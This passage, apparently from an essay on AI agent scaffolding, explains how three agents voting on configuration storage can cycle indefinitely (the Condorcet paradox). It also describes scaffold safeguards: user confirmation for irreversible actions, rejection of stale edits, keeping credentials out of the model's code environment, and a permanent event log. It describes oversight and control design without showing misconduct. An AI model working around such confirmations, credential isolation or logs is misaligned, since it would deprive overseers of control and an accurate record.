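Each agent's ranking is coherent, but two of the three agents prefer environment variables to the plain file, two prefer the database to environment variables, and two prefer the plain file to the database. If the team puts each proposed rewrite to a majority vote, it will cycle through the three ways of storing settings indefinitely. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Training each model to be more consistent would not remove the cycle, but a scaffold could, for example by letting one agent decide or by closing the question after a vote.

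Other parts of a scaffold are likely to stay because they don't depend on a weakness in the model. A scaffold can ask the user to confirm an action that is hard to reverse, or reject an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Anthropic's newer system keeps passwords and access keys out of the environment where the model's code runs, so security doesn't depend on assumptions about what the model can't do.

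That system also stores every event in a permanent log outside the context window. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy can resume from the last event, and the model can reread what happened before an earlier decision. Developers could count the reversals in the log and use them in training.
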